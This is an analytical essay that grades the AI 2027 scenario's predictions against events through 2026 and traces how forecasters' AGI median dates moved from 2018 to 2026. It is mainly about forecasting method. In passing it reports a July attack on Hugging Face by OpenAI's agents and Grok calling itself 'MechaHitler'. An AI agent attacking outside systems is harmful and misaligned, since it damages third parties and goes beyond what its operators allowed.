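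The size of training runs was a possible exception to the growth in computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were extremely unsure, because companies no longer say how much computing power they use.

The choice of average made a large difference. Combining categories gave between 58 and 66 percent, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. If those seven averaged 100 percent, the other eight would have averaged about 53.

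Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category averages because they are much less sure what abilities a given amount of computing power will produce than how much of it companies will have. An older forecast supports their choice. A reader of their post on LessWrong quoted Scott Alexander's review of a timelines model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, but her whole estimate was off because her model had algorithms improving by 30 percent a year when the real figure was about 200 percent.

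### Predictions without numbers

The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. In the scenario's account of 2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people use them, while specialised coding agents begin to change how programmers work. Observer also thought this account had held up well. It reported that agents did very well at coding, but that OpenAI's and Perplexity's web browsers with built-in agents had struggled to find users and a shopping feature OpenAI tested with Walmart had disappointing results.

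Some of the other correct predictions were easy to make. The scenario describes companies training models to follow a written specification of their behaviour, which the authors admit was already happening when they published. It also says that chatbots no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors listed this as a potential counterexample but weren't sure it counted, because their prediction excluded behaviour that users had prompted, and users had partly prompted this.

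Readers found several verdicts too generous. AI 2027 had predicted that models would be updated "frequently", and one reader gave that prediction a B because it didn't specify how often. Another pointed out that, on the authors' own graph, Agent-1, the scenario's internal model of late 2025, seemed to need an 80 percent time horizon of between a week and a month of work. No real model had reached that, so the reader asked how predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct. A third disputed that AI's ability to help make bioweapons was on track. The authors had cited the higher risk levels that OpenAI and Anthropic assigned to their models, but Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the higher level.

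The AI Futures Project also left one wrong prediction out of its grading. One reader recalled that in the scenario, the leading company uses its best model internally for months before the public gets anything similar. By early 2026, the delay seemed to be about a month. The AI Futures Project agreed and said it had forgotten to mention this.

No one can yet grade what the scenario says about whether AI systems share their makers' goals. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that researchers can't measure this the way they measure coding ability, so a claim that a model is aligned stands until something goes wrong.

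### One set of measurements and two curves

METR's time horizons were growing at either 66 or 104 percent of the pace AI 2027 predicted, depending on which version of the predicted curve is used. The graph originally shared contained an error, and the 66 percent figure comes from comparison with its curve. The correction replaced that curve with a central one from simulations the April 2025 model had already produced, chosen from those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Compared with the corrected curve, the pace is 104 percent. On its own, a pace of 104 percent would put the scenario's January 2027 in December 2026, and 66 percent would put it almost a year later.

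The published graph is the right one for judging the authors' public record, since it is the prediction readers saw. The corrected curve is better for judging whether AI is on course for automated coding in 2027, because it shows what the authors' model implied. But forecasters who correct a prediction after seeing the data can easily stop looking for errors once the result improves. Lifland and Kokotajlo reduced this risk by reporting both numbers. They added that their newer model would have given a result between the two if they had used it in April 2025.

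Staying on pace will also be harder in 2026 than it was through 2025. The corrected curve reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the METR figure for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 as 4 hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would require the horizon to double almost five times in about nine months, or about once every two months. That is twice as fast as Kokotajlo's estimate of the current trend.

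A newer model from the AI 2027 team makes the target higher still. When the team adjusted it to match the scenario's speed, it gave a time horizon of about a year by the end of 2026. A reader asked whether the prediction was three weeks or a year. The two are about four doublings apart, so the team could describe any result in between as either ahead of the scenario or behind it.

### Why research uplift scored 17 percent

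The authors gave themselves their lowest score, 17 percent, for the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. Second Thoughts, a blog that compares rival views of AI's future, argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, since faster research drives the scenario's events in 2027. According to Second Thoughts, the headline score of 65 percent mainly reflected other things, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction.

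Kokotajlo replied that the 17 percent was harsh. After he and his co-authors published the scenario, METR released a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. They concluded that they had overestimated the uplift from AI in early 2025. By the end of that year, they thought uplift had reached about the level they had assumed for the start. In Kokotajlo's view, uplift had grown at roughly the predicted rate but had been lower than predicted throughout.

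Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.5 during 2025, and it actually rose from 1.13 to 1.33. The gain of 0.2 matches the prediction, but only 0.03 of it is above the scenario's starting value, so the multiplier is 15 percent.

Lifland added that nobody can observe this quantity directly, so the authors' figure was an educated guess. He also wrote that it meant progress was 17 percent slower than predicted, but that would be a multiplier of 0.83. He called the number low in the same comment, so he presumably meant 17 percent as fast as predicted. Second Thoughts corrected its post after these replies.

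The authors are right that 17 percent is a poor description of how fast uplift was growing. But uplift was still lower than predicted, which counts against the scenario because AI research speeds up only as much as the actual uplift allows. The shortfall is better described as a delay. If uplift follows the predicted path nine months late, the pace multiplier is zero after nine months, 50 percent after 18 months and 75 percent after three years. Anyone who used these multipliers to stretch the scenario's timeline would first give dates that were far too late and then keep moving them earlier, even though the delay had stayed at nine months.

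Uplift also has a large effect on the overall grade. If there were five equally weighted categories, changing this guess from 17 to 100 percent would raise the average from 65 to 82 percent.

### The August regrading

Lifland and colleagues said in August that the pace was between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Kokotajlo used 75 percent for his own forecast. They calculated that a leading company would have an Automated Coder by mid-2027 at that pace, and by early 2028 at 60 percent.

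They thought their account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but their account of mid-2026 less so. In the mid-2026 account, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes getting computing power a high priority. The authors believed they would have heard if this had happened. They still thought the scenario's figure of 12 percent for China's share of computing power was reasonable, and that its six-month gap between the best Chinese models and the leader was about right. In the scenario, the leading American company also has good enough security by then to keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, but the authors thought OpenAI and Anthropic did not have security that good.

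AI 2027's largest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey its forecasters had chosen to measure this showed no progress. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better one, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader replied that they were probably noticing the reactions of people who already cared about AI, and that the survey deserved more trust than their impressions. As evidence, the reader said most of the public had ignored or dismissed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

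One author then suggested leaving public attention out of the calculation, because AI improves at the same speed whether or not the public notices. That is a good reason, but it applied equally when the authors chose the measure. They thought of it only after the prediction had failed, and dropping the measure would make their estimated dates earlier, so an outsider will reasonably give the reason less credit.

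### Faster progress or different questions

Several changes to the set of predictions make the two gradings hard to compare. The authors removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which probably raised the result because these included the SWE-bench miss. They also removed the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which probably lowered it because these had mostly been on pace. They left out a forecast of the leading Chinese company's computing power because they had too little data. In February they made one estimate of research uplift, but in August they made separate estimates for public models and models that companies use internally.

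Some of the rise from 65 to 75 percent did come from events. The February grading put revenue and valuation at a combined 80 percent. Valuation alone was at 44 percent, so revenue must have been at about 116. A few months later, Lifland told Second Thoughts that valuations were about on trend and that revenue was further ahead than before. Even if revenue had stayed at 116 percent, on-trend valuations would have raised the category to about 108. In an average of five equal categories, that adds between five and six points, more than half of the rise. The rest could easily come from the changes to the set.

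If we take both grades at face value despite those changes, progress in 2026 was faster than either grade, because each is an average since April 2025. Nine months at 65 percent, through the end of 2025, covers 5.9 months of the scenario. By mid-August 2026, 16.5 months at 75 percent covers 12.4. Events therefore covered 6.5 months of the scenario in the last 7.5 months, a pace of 87 percent. Replacing 75 percent with the ends of the range given for the August grade puts that pace between 76 and 120 percent.

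A fixed delay fits the two grades just as well. If events fell about three months behind the scenario in 2025 and then kept up with it exactly, the multiplier would be 65 percent at the end of 2025 and 81 percent in mid-August, near the middle of the new range. The scenario's January 2027 would then arrive in April 2027, four months earlier than a constant pace of 75 percent implies. Two gradings can't show which description is right. Grading the February predictions again with August data, and reporting that result beside the new one, would have separated the effect of events from the effect of changes in the set of predictions.

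### Grades from outside

The *AI 2027* team chose the predictions, measures and weights, and estimated some of the outcomes themselves. In February they chose the least flattering of three averages, which gave 65 percent rather than 75 or 84. But a low grade could also have suited them, because their timelines had lengthened over 2025 and a slow pace agreed with what they already believed. By August they believed in somewhat shorter timelines and found a faster pace. In the August post they conceded that a similar bias might have influenced how they set their model's inputs, though they had tried not to look at the results first.

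Outsiders have mostly reached similar conclusions about 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written around the start of October that year, judged that the predictions for mid-2025 had largely come true and that progress was about a month behind the scenario. A one-month delay means progress ran at 67 percent of the scenario's pace if measured over the first three months, or 83 percent if measured over six. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the scenario's timeline models before publication and expected superhuman coders to take longer. Its forecasters found the scenario far-fetched at the time, but a year later they called many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

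These graders don't all count the same things. *AI 2027 Tracker* followed 53 of the scenario's predictions for about a year and found that the predicted risks were arriving before the predicted capabilities, a difference that an average across both would hide. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* argues that agents are behind the scenario's schedule, and a commenter there warned that OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, probably has serious grading faults.

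Naam makes a more basic objection, that time horizons on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. In November 2026 he compared the scenario's original curve with data on real tasks inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks, 16 minutes at OpenAI. On the scenario's curve, AI should by then have been handling tasks that take months. He puts the overestimate at more than a hundredfold and says the gap is growing.

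Part of that gap arises because the two scales measure different things. An expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. Naam accepts this and says the scenario's authors had also warned of such a gap, but a tenfold difference doesn't explain a hundredfold one. He also uses the original curve, which contained the error. His evidence doesn't contradict the 1.04 multiplier, because that compares benchmark scores with predicted ones. But it suggests that a scenario can be on schedule by that measure while AI is much less useful to researchers than the scenario's authors expected.

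### What would count as leaving the track

A pace multiplier can be calculated for any positive amount of progress. If a predicted event doesn't happen by its date, the multiplier falls and the scenario's timeline gets longer, but the scenario is not rejected. Lifland and Kokotajlo's third step allows for events that go in an entirely different direction, but the February grading sets no threshold for deciding when that has happened.

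Good grades for 2025 and 2026 are also weak evidence about 2027. Second Thoughts argues that people who expect an explosive acceleration and people who expect a slower, messier process make much the same predictions until AI is very advanced. Suppose ten independent predictions each had a 90 percent chance of coming true on the explosive view and an 80 percent chance on the slower one. If all ten came true, the odds in favour of the explosive view would rise by a factor of only 3.2. Lifland replied that plenty of earlier evidence would distinguish the two, but that people would have to interpret it carefully, and he worried that they wouldn't update on it. He and Kokotajlo had written in February that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to be highly confident whether the acceleration would begin in 2027.

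One sign that the scenario is failing would be multipliers that keep moving apart. In February they already ranged from 17 percent for research uplift to about 116 percent for revenue, and no single adjustment to the timeline's speed fits both. Multipliers based on guesses can also change very quickly. By November, Lifland and colleagues described AI-driven acceleration as five months ahead of the scenario. If revenue and benchmarks stayed on schedule for another two years while careful measurements of research speed stayed far behind, the average might still look respectable, but AI would not be speeding up research as the scenario describes.

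Another reason to abandon the scenario would be a predicted date that slips by a year for every year that passes. At August's pace, 75 percent of the scenario's, the events it places in January 2027 would happen in August 2027. For that date to slip by a full year over the next twelve months, progress would have to drop to about a fifth of the scenario's pace. Two such years in a row should be enough, because by then the stretched calendar would predict only further delay.

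The most important test comes after a leading company has an Automated Coder. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives a year later, which would become a year and a half at 65 percent of the scenario's pace. If a company had an Automated Coder for three years, nobody deliberately slowed development, and AI still couldn't match top experts, the scenario's central claim would be false even if every earlier prediction had come true on time.

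## How individual forecasters' dates moved, 2018 to 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their own median dates for AGI for years, which gives a longer record than the gradings of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier until 2022, later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Lifland's moved in much the same way but was a few years later. Their stated reasons suggest that events caused only some of these revisions. Others came from new forecasting models, a corrected mistake and the opinions of people they knew.

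### The dated medians

The AI Futures Project compiled a history of both men's medians, mostly from public statements. It uses AGI to mean TED-AI, although some of the older statements were about other milestones.

| Kokotajlo's forecast | AGI median | Basis or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (reconstructed) | 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (reconstructed) | Raised that chance to 40% |
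| November 2020 | 2030 | 50% chance of a "point of no return" by then |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None recorded; he joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic; the pretraining slowdown |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Broadly agreed with Greenblatt after a conversation |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
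| January 2026 | December 2030 | New forecasting model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | Several methods gave similar dates for AC |

The team inferred the medians for 2018 and early 2020 from forecasts Kokotajlo had entered on Metaculus. Each forecast gives only one point on a distribution, so the median depends on the assumed shape. If the yearly chance is constant, his 2018 forecast of 30 percent by 2040 implies a median of about 2061 instead of the team's 2070, and his early 2020 forecast of 40 percent implies about 2047 instead of 2050. His median moved earlier in either case, but the size of the move is uncertain by years.

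The drop from 2050 to 2030 also partly reflects a change in the event being forecast. Kokotajlo's November 2020 statement was about the point of no return, after which people could no longer do much to prevent an AI catastrophe. That point need not coincide with AGI. The last two rows are less directly sourced than the others. The April date is the January date minus a year and a half, the amount by which Kokotajlo and colleagues said their TED-AI medians had shifted. The August date comes from a reader of the AI Futures Project's update who quoted Kokotajlo's forecast page.

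Kokotajlo repeated the 2027 date several times between December 2022 and January 2025. Lifland told AXRP that the date reflected Kokotajlo's view that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so companies mainly had to train it for those. A median normally drifts later as years pass without AGI, so Kokotajlo needed some evidence of faster progress to keep his at 2027 for two years. He perhaps didn't need much, since he probably gave AGI little chance of arriving in 2023 or 2024.

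| Lifland's forecast | AGI median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Roughly shared the researcher Holden Karnofsky's view |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4, and perhaps Ajeya Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly, time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a timelines model; high RE-Bench scores |
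| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model's dates for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to that model; METR's trial with programmers |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the next model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | No real change |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |

In August 2026 Lifland's median for AC moved earlier again, from mid-2030 to January 2030. Lifland and colleagues report that he gave AC a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070. Kokotajlo's corresponding dates were January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range was wide enough that his median could move by a couple of years and leave most of his distribution where it was.

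### What moved them

Most of the stated reasons fall into four groups.

| Reason | Moved dates earlier | Moved dates later |
|---|---|---|
| News about AI | MATH and MMLU, 2022; GPT-4; RE-Bench, 2024; coding agents, 2026 | Pretraining slowdown; METR's trial; slower progress than in *AI 2027* |
| New or changed models | Lifland, December 2024 and April 2025; both, August 2026 | Kokotajlo, February 2025 and January 2026; Lifland, November 2025 |
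| Corrected errors | – | Lifland, July 2025 |
| Other people's opinions | Lifland, 2024; both slightly, April 2026 | Kokotajlo, August 2025 |

The sorting is rough. Lifland says he has forgotten exactly why he revised his forecast in January 2024 and again that summer, and the reasons people give years later tend to be tidier than their original thinking. Several revisions also belong in more than one row, since new data changes a model's output.

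Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their forecasts in opposite directions after the team built its first timelines model. The model predicted earlier dates than Lifland had expected, so he moved his forecast from 2035 to 2032 and then to 2031. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 because of one of the model's methods, which estimates when AI will master a benchmark and then adds time for the gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. This convergence is what we would expect if both men learned something from a model whose answer fell between their forecasts.

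Revisions caused by a new forecasting model are hard to use in any test of bias, because they can occur when nothing in the world has changed. The martingale property still loosely applies, so a forecaster who expects the next version of a model to give later dates should adopt a later date before building it. But nobody can work out all the consequences of their assumptions in advance, so a new model can surprise its makers even when it contains no new data.

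One such surprise came with the new model of December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defended the use of intuition, arguing that any serious forecaster has to weigh many considerations that no model includes. Yet a reader of the project's post quoted one of its authors as having felt that AI was moving faster than the model implied. The author decided that this intuition was probably wrong and adopted later dates. The reader asked why anyone else should trust a forecast whose maker didn't. Three months later the project moved its dates earlier again, so the intuition did better than the model in this case, though a single case doesn't show that it usually would.

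### The evidence for later dates

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. By the end of 2024, scaling it up seemed to be improving AI companies' models less than before. Kokotajlo gave the argument about benchmarks and gaps as his main reason for moving his forecast to 2028, but he suspected that it persuaded him only because events such as this slowdown had already changed his intuitions. If he was right, the slowdown and the argument were not independent reasons for the move. The slowdown has since come to look less permanent. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the team's modellers, mentioned rumours of a "pretraining overhang", or gains that companies had yet to make, which might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend.

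The correction in Lifland's record began in June 2025, when a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a milestone slightly more demanding than AC. One of its two methods extrapolated the growth of METR's time horizon. In some simulations the horizon doubled at a steady rate, before accounting for AI's help with research, and in others each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last.

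With the central inputs, the first doubling took 4.5 months. The total time for endlessly many doublings, each 10 percent shorter, is then

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reached an infinite time horizon in less than four years, whether AI could now do tasks of 15 minutes or of a nanosecond, because the starting horizon doesn't appear in the sum. A Reddit user tested a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times too short, in the full simulation, which also varied the doubling time and included steadier curves. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

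titotal also objected that the authors had treated the 10 percent figure as certain, though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model, and that they had little evidence for it. One of their arguments pointed the wrong way. They had reasoned that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, which made a speed-up more likely. But if the older models had really existed for months before their release, then progress from one model to the next was slower than the release dates suggest.

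Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 under a scheme that rewards people for finding mistakes, withdrew the argument about release dates and agreed that a graph they had shared was misleading. They kept the accelerating curve, to which Lifland had given a 45 percent chance. They mainly argued that some important influences can't yet be measured, and that a model that includes guesses about them is better than one that omits them, and they called theirs the least bad model available. A revised version moved the median date for a superhuman coder from 2027 or 2028 to 2029 or 2030, but still gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of one by the end of 2027.

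They first replied that the critique wasn't strong enough to move their overall median much. Lifland later added a note that it plausibly would, and in July he moved his AGI median later by two years. His own median for a superhuman coder had already been 2030 when the model gave earlier dates, because he expected the model to contain mistakes of some kind.

An accelerating curve isn't absurd in itself. Suppose the quality of a person's work rises steadily with the time they spend on it, while an AI's work starts at a higher level but improves more slowly. The AI's time horizon is the task length beyond which the person does better. If a later AI improves as quickly per hour as the person does, the person never overtakes it, and its horizon is infinite. The team offered this example to a physicist who had objected to the December model. He had argued that an AI would be superhuman long before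 its horizon became infinite, since a software engineer puts perhaps ten years of solid work into a whole career. The team accepted that a steady curve with a lower requirement was a reasonable alternative.

titotal's better point was that the forecast hardly depended on the measurements. A curve that gives nearly the same date for minutes and nanoseconds gets most of its answer from the assumed 10 percent. Another commenter complained that the authors had tuned the model to match their intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to, conceded that he probably had to some extent, and agreed that so many adjustable inputs were a reason for distrust.

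Correcting errors can also produce one-sided revisions if only one side looks for the errors. People who found *AI 2027* far-fetched had more reason to spend weeks on its code than people who agreed with it, and they were looking for mistakes that made its dates too early. Lifland was right to correct the mistakes titotal found, but mistakes that made the dates too late were less likely to be found.

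Lifland's other reason in July was "downlift", the slowdown METR found when experienced programmers used AI. In an invented example, AGI needs 36 months of research at normal speed. A forecast that assumes AI makes research 1.3 times as fast puts AGI about 28 months away. Dropping that assumption moves the forecast eight months later, even if nothing else in it changes.

The trial measured how long the work took, so it was better evidence about productivity than people's impressions were. It was weaker evidence about AGI dates because it tested the tools of one period and could not show how quickly they were improving, which matters more over several years than the starting level. METR later found a small speed-up, which removed some of the reason for moving forecasts later, particularly as METR thought the true speed-up was larger.

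### The reversal of April 2026

By the start of 2026 both men had been moving later for most of a year. In April, Kokotajlo's median for AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four changes to the model's inputs:

- They adopted a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend than the old one.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
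- They shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo cut the 80 percent time horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Evidence from outside the model supported the same conclusion. Nine months after its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. The grading of *AI 2027* found that events had moved at 65 percent of the pace it predicted, which also implied AC in 2028.

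A few months of new results alone could not have justified the shorter doubling time. Over five months, a horizon grows by a factor of 1.9 if it doubles every 5.5 months and 2.4 if it doubles every four. Errors in measuring one or two models can easily hide that difference. The case for the change therefore rested mostly on METR's revised measurements and a second look at older data, so some of the evidence already existed when the team was moving its dates later.

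Kokotajlo's lower requirement is harder to check. Reducing the required time horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. On a steady trend, that would be roughly a third of his whole revision. The forecast already included Opus 4.6's measured time horizon, so also using the model to lower the requirement risks counting it twice. Kokotajlo could answer that the model was more useful than its horizon suggested, so a shorter horizon would be enough for AC. That is a legitimate reason, but it depends on his impression of the model, and he had no comparable rule for how a disappointing model would change the requirement.

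### "As fast as is technically feasible"

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues announced that their forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. The team's earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns. In practice the forecasters had not thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

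Switching to a forecast that assumes no slowdown can make a date earlier without any news about AI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development, and a 10 percent chance if somebody does. With a 20 percent chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent. If the forecaster starts publishing the 50 percent figure instead, the published probability rises by eight points. If the cumulative probability grows by 16 points a year around the median, the median moves half a year earlier.

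Nobody can subtract this effect from the August revisions, because the authors had previously made different assumptions from one another. The change made no difference for any author who had always ignored slowdowns, but it accounts for part of the move to earlier dates for any author who had allowed for them. Forecasts from before August 2026 are therefore only approximately comparable with those from August onward.

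Forecasts that assume no slowdown are more useful for deciding whether to slow AI down, but someone who simply wants to know when AGI will come is better served by forecasts that allow for one. The two kinds of forecast differ more as a slowdown becomes more likely. The team could serve both readers, and continue the old series, by publishing the chance of a slowdown beside each conditional date.

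### Do Kokotajlo's revisions come in runs?

Kokotajlo moved his median earlier four times up to 2022, then later four times, then earlier in April and August 2026. In November Lifland and colleagues put SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, which adds a seventh move earlier. If each of the 11 revisions were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur about 55 percent of the time, so the record does not support the claim that he moves in only one direction.

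The order of the revisions is more unusual. The 11 revisions form three runs of moves in the same direction, while a random order would give about six on average. Seven moves earlier and four later can come in 330 orders. Two of those have two runs and nine have three, so the chance of three runs or fewer is 11 in 330, or about 3 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, that is evidence that his revisions cluster.

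The result depends heavily on which revisions one counts.

| Revisions counted | Earlier | Later | Chance of three runs or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, from 2018 to November 2026 | 7 | 4 | 3% |
| Leaving out November 2026 | 6 | 4 | 5% |
| Merging November 2025 and January 2026 | 7 | 3 | 8% |
| Leaving out the two reconstructed dates | 5 | 4 | 7% |
| Forecasts from August 2021 to April 2026 only | 2 | 4 | 40% |

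There is a good case for merging the two small revisions. In August 2025 Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2029, and in November he said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Those could easily be the same forecast, but they count as a revision because the team treats any bare year as the middle of that year.

The last row leaves out the reconstructed dates, the statement about a point of no return and everything after the change of condition. The rest is the most consistent part of the record, but it has too few revisions for the test to detect anything. Lifland's medians up to April 2026 moved earlier six times and later twice, also in three runs, which would happen by chance 29 percent of the time.

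The direction of a revision can depend on which statistic is used. The reader who quoted Kokotajlo's August forecast noticed that his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25 to 23 percent and that his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028. Both changes point to a later date, but his median moved earlier because he now put more probability on 2028 and less on the distant future. The new assumption of no slowdown should have raised the probability for the end of 2027, if it had any effect, so the evidence that lowered it may have been stronger than the two-point drop suggests.

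If the clustering is real, Kokotajlo may respond slowly, as Nordhaus's economists did, and spread one justified revision over several updates. The four times he moved his date later, in 2025 and early 2026, fit that description. A forecaster who had taken in the pretraining slowdown and the weaknesses of the first model at once might have gone from 2027 to 2030 in one step.

But the news may have come in runs too. In 2025 the best SWE-bench score fell short of the forecast, METR found that AI slowed programmers down, and titotal found mistakes in the model. Early 2026 brought Opus 4.6 and a boom in coding agents. Forecasters outside the team also pushed their dates back in 2025. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026), a Romanian retelling of the Guardian's article, quotes Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, as saying that many people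 did so as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. If many people moved together, they were probably reacting to shared news, though perhaps also to each other.

Some of the dates would also have moved later just because time passed without AGI. Between August 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved 11 months later. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, the median would move one month later for each month without AGI, which would account for five of the 11 months. The runs test counts this drift as a response to evidence, so it finds clustering in any period when little else happens.

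Another reason to be careful with the 3 percent is that the pattern of earlier, later and earlier again is obvious from the dates, and a test chosen because a pattern looks striking tends to confirm it. The next ten revisions would be a fairer sample if Kokotajlo kept to one milestone and one condition.

### Cotra's and Greenblatt's revisions

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimate of algorithmic progress turned out far too low, revised her published dates less often. Her 2020 report had a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had somewhat lowered her standard for what counts as transformative. Kokotajlo's median went from 2050 to 2027 over roughly the same period. Both moved earlier, but a single revision by Cotra is no evidence of how either of them responds to disappointing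 news.

Greenblatt's record is more informative because he has moved in both directions and explains his reasons at length. In April 2026 he gave a median of about early 2031 for the full automation of AI research, with a 25 percent chance by mid-2028. A reader pointed out that this was about two years earlier than the date he gave after GPT-5's release in August 2025. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress, more help from AI in research, and time horizons to start accelerating sooner. After looking at his numbers more closely, he moved his date slightly later and said his views were evidently not very stable on reflection.

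If, as that comment suggests, a few days of careful thought can move a date without any news, then small revisions from one quarter to the next may be noise. That noise would add runs to the record by chance, making real clustering harder to see.

In his Redwood Research post on Anthropic's prediction, Greenblatt committed to moving his median to the start of 2031 if AI kept to a very fast schedule through June 2026. His median had reached early 2031 by April, although progress was probably slower than that schedule. If both medians are for the same milestone, he responded to the evidence more strongly than he had said he would. Kokotajlo and Lifland made no such commitments before the April update, so nobody can check their updates this way.

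Another commitment is in the title of a post that appears to be Greenblatt's, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. The post is on the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Anthropic's own survey had reported a speed-up of about that size, but Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labour was 1.7x, so he evidently didn't think the condition had been met. Such a commitment works only if people agree on how to measure the result.

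### Dates that rest on colleagues' dates

These forecasters know each other well. Greenblatt thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion on his Anthropic post. In 2024 Lifland moved his forecast to 2035, which he attributes partly to the people he was spending time with. In 2021 he had discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who expected AGI soon.

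A colleague's date already reflects how the colleague read METR's measurements, the latest models and everything else that both forecasters have seen. A forecaster who has already used that evidence and then moves towards the colleague's date may be counting it twice. An argument is different because the forecaster can examine the reasoning, as Kokotajlo could when Lifland and Jurkovic persuaded him that benchmarks leave out much of real work.

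Kokotajlo's August forecast shows how much deference can affect a forecast. In the team's simple uplift model, he set the present uplift at 2 and the uplift required for AC at 20, so the excess over 1 had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

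AC arrives after 21 months, in May 2028, if each doubling takes five months, and after 15 months, in November 2027, if each takes 3.5. Deference may therefore have moved this version of the forecast as much as six months later. Greenblatt's opinion also influenced the forecast through his estimate of 1.7, one of the figures Kokotajlo used to judge the present uplift.

This was probably sensible. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, and averaging with careful colleagues usually reduces error. But it would be a mistake to treat the resulting dates as independent. If the errors of three forecasters have a correlation of 0.7, their three dates contain about as much information as 1.25 independent ones. Three similar medians from this circle should persuade a reader only slightly more than one.

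Deferring to people at AI companies is different, because they have seen unreleased models. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to company researchers who expected automated AI research even sooner than the team did. They argued that if nobody at the companies had expected AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so some people there expecting it must make it slightly more likely. The argument is valid, but the evidence is weak, because companies employ many researchers and some would probably expect early automation whether or not it was close.

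One reader of the August update told the AI Futures Project that if Kokotajlo and Lifland couldn't persuade each other, their work wouldn't change his own view much. Another replied that it was informative for forecasters with similar information to reach such different dates. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AC medians were about two years apart in April and slightly further apart in August, so neither had simply adopted the other's date. But both had moved to later dates in the second half of 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026, so they may have been reacting in the same way to the same news and to each other.

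Each forecaster could write down a date before every discussion and publish it with their date afterwards. Readers would know how much of a revision came from evidence and how much from colleagues, and they could run the tests for bias on the dates that nobody else had influenced.

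## The November 2026 revisions after METR's report on Anthropic

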